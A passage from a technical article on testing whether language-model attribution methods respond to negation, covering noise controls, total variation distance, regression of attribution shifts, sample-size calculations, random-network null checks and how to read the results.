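| Paraphrase | 0.3 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Negation | 3.0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Without the controls, the three methods would look identical. Method A is sensitive to the negation, because its attributions change far more under the negation than under any control. The change in Method B's scores is mostly noise, since rerunning the method on the same prompt changes them almost as much as the negation does. Method C has no random noise, but changing "indeed" to "truly" affects it about as much as changing "indeed" to "not".

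For random noise, researchers can also correct the similarity directly. If the noise in each run is independent, the observed correlation is roughly

$$r_{\text{observed}} \approx r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_+\,\rho_-}$$

where $\rho_+$ and $\rho_-$ are the correlations between repeated runs on the affirmative and negated prompts. If both equal the repeated-run figure in the table, the true correlation is about 0.63 for method A and 0.95 for method B. Method B's underlying attributions therefore hardly respond to the negation. The correction leaves method C at 0.60, because its problem is not random noise.

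The right lower limit for a correlation can also be above zero. *Surrogate Fidelity* shuffled one model's attributions among parts of the text that shared a content-free property and had received the same answers. The shuffled attributions still explained a median of 17.5% of the variation in another model's attributions. In a coherency test, two attributions might agree because both give the last word a high score. Comparing attributions for prompts that share a template but differ in subject would show how much agreement comes from the template alone.

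### Measuring how much the prediction changed

Because the logits often respond to a negation that leaves the top token unchanged, the test should use a graded measure instead of sorting pairs by top token. The simplest is the size of the change in the contrast, $|\Delta(P')-\Delta(P)|$, where $P$ is the original prompt and $P'$ the edited one. It says nothing about other tokens, so researchers should also compare the full distributions, for example with the total variation distance:

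$$\mathrm{TV}(P,P')=\frac{1}{2}\sum_t \bigl|\,p(t\mid P)-p(t\mid P')\,\bigr|$$

This distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. In the earlier example, the probability of "hungry" falls from 0.9 to 0.3, so the distance is at least 0.6. A switch from "full" to "stuffed" can give a distance as small as 0.01 if each word's probability changes by only 0.01.

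A graded measure also avoids the threshold that Amara and colleagues found hard to set. One can then estimate how the attributions respond to the prediction and to the wording separately:

$$D_{ia}=\alpha_i+\beta\,g_{ia}+\gamma\,w_{ia}+\varepsilon_{ia}$$

Here $D_{ia}$ is how far the attribution of sentence $i$ moves under edit $a$, $g_{ia}$ is the change in the prediction, $w_{ia}$ is the amount of wording changed, and $\varepsilon_{ia}$ is the remaining error. Repeated runs have $g=w=0$, so they determine $\alpha_i$, the noise floor for that sentence. A positive $\beta$ means that, for the same amount of rewording, attributions move further when the prediction changes more. A large $\gamma$ with a $\beta$ near zero describes method C. The relationship may not be linear, so it helps to plot the data first.

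The test also needs some edits that are certain to change the prediction, to confirm that it can detect a response. Amara and colleagues suggest changing the grammatical number of a subject, which changes the verb form that should follow. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) used a similar idea to test contrastive attributions on agreement between determiners and nouns. For example, if the text so far ends in "these", then "these" should get the credit for the model preferring "books" to "book". If a method misses this, its failure to respond to "not" is little evidence of a problem with negation in particular.

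### How many pairs the test needs

In the Mistral experiment, Amara and colleagues compared 90 pairs with matching predictions and 177 with different ones. If the similarities in both groups have a standard deviation of 0.1, which is an assumption because the paper doesn't report it, the standard error of the difference is

$$\mathrm{SE}=0.1\sqrt{\frac{1}{90}+\frac{1}{177}}\approx 0.013$$

A difference below about 0.025 could then easily be chance. For a test at the usual 5% level to have an 80% probability of detecting a real difference, that difference would have to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 0.036. For rankings of five words, the cosine varies so little that 0.036 corresponds to a difference of about 0.2 in Spearman's correlation.

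This calculation treats the pairs as independent, but many are variants of one another. Suppose they came in families of ten, each family within one group, and similarities within a family had a correlation of 0.3. The 267 pairs would then contain only as much information as 72 independent ones, and the standard error would be about 0.025. Using a wider range of sentences would help more than adding variants of the same ones.

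Using every sentence in all four comparisons gives more precise estimates than splitting the sentences into groups. Assuming the same standard deviation, and a correlation of 0.5 between a sentence's similarity under negation and under the neutral edit, 267 independent sentences would give a standard error of 0.006, less than half that of the split design. Each sentence also serves as its own control, so differences in length or subject between groups no longer matter.

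### Explainers that pass without knowing anything

With a fixed contrast, an explainer that returns one random ranking per predicted token no longer passes, because the target never changes. But an explainer can still pass by giving every word position a fixed random weight and multiplying all the weights by the value of the contrast. Its rankings stay the same under repeated runs and under control edits that barely change the contrast, and they reverse completely if the negation changes the sign of the contrast. This looks like perfect sensitivity, although the random weights contain no information about what any word does.

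*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends testing explanations against explicit alternatives, such as the same network with random weights. The title refers to a study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to social scenes in a dead fish's brain. If a method's attributions respond to "not" as strongly in random networks as in the trained one, the response doesn't depend on anything the model has learned. With twenty random networks, the smallest possible $p$-value is 1/21, just below 0.05. Repeated runs can't replace this check, because they reduce random error but don't show whether the measurement supports the claim.

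Passing such checks may not be enough. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested a common method of labelling a language model's internal features by the next token for which each is most active. The method rejected all 16 meaningless features in the test. But when the researchers removed the features it accepted, only 45% had a specific effect on predicting the labelled token, compared with 0.5% of matched control features. The labels were therefore informative, but more than half were wrong or at least unconfirmed.

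The equivalent check for attributions is to change individual words and measure the contrast again. If "amphibian" scores −4 and "animal" scores 2, replacing "amphibian" with a less specific word should usually move the contrast further than replacing "animal" does, and in the opposite direction. The fraudulent explainer's scores would predict this only by luck.

### Reading the results

Researchers should look at the change in the model before the change in the attribution. If the negation barely changes the contrast or the full distribution, the pair can't show whether the method is sensitive, but it can still show whether the method is stable. If the model does respond to the negation and not to the controls, the results have these likely meanings:

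| How far the attributions move | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Far more under negation than under any control | The method is sensitive to the negation, if its scores also predict the effects of changing single words |
| About equally in all four comparisons, and a lot | The method is too noisy, and needs more samples per run |
| Little on repeated runs, but equally under neutral edits and negation | The method reacts to wording |
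| A lot whenever "not" appears, even where it doesn't affect the statement | The method reacts to the word "not", not to what it negates |
| More under paraphrase than under negation, but little under neutral edits | The paraphrases change too much, or the model processes them differently |
| Hardly at all in any comparison | The method misses the response, or rankings hide it |

In the last case, the scores may have changed without changing how the words rank. If "not" scores 3 and "indeed" scores 0.5 but both rank first, the rankings are identical even though the scores changed clearly in response to the edit.

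If the attribution changes a lot under negation but the prediction hardly changes, the explanation may be noise, or the model may have reached nearly the same prediction in a different way. The neutral edit helps to identify noise. To find out whether the model reached the prediction differently, researchers would have to intervene inside it, as Yoon and colleagues did when they copied activity from one prompt's run into the other's.
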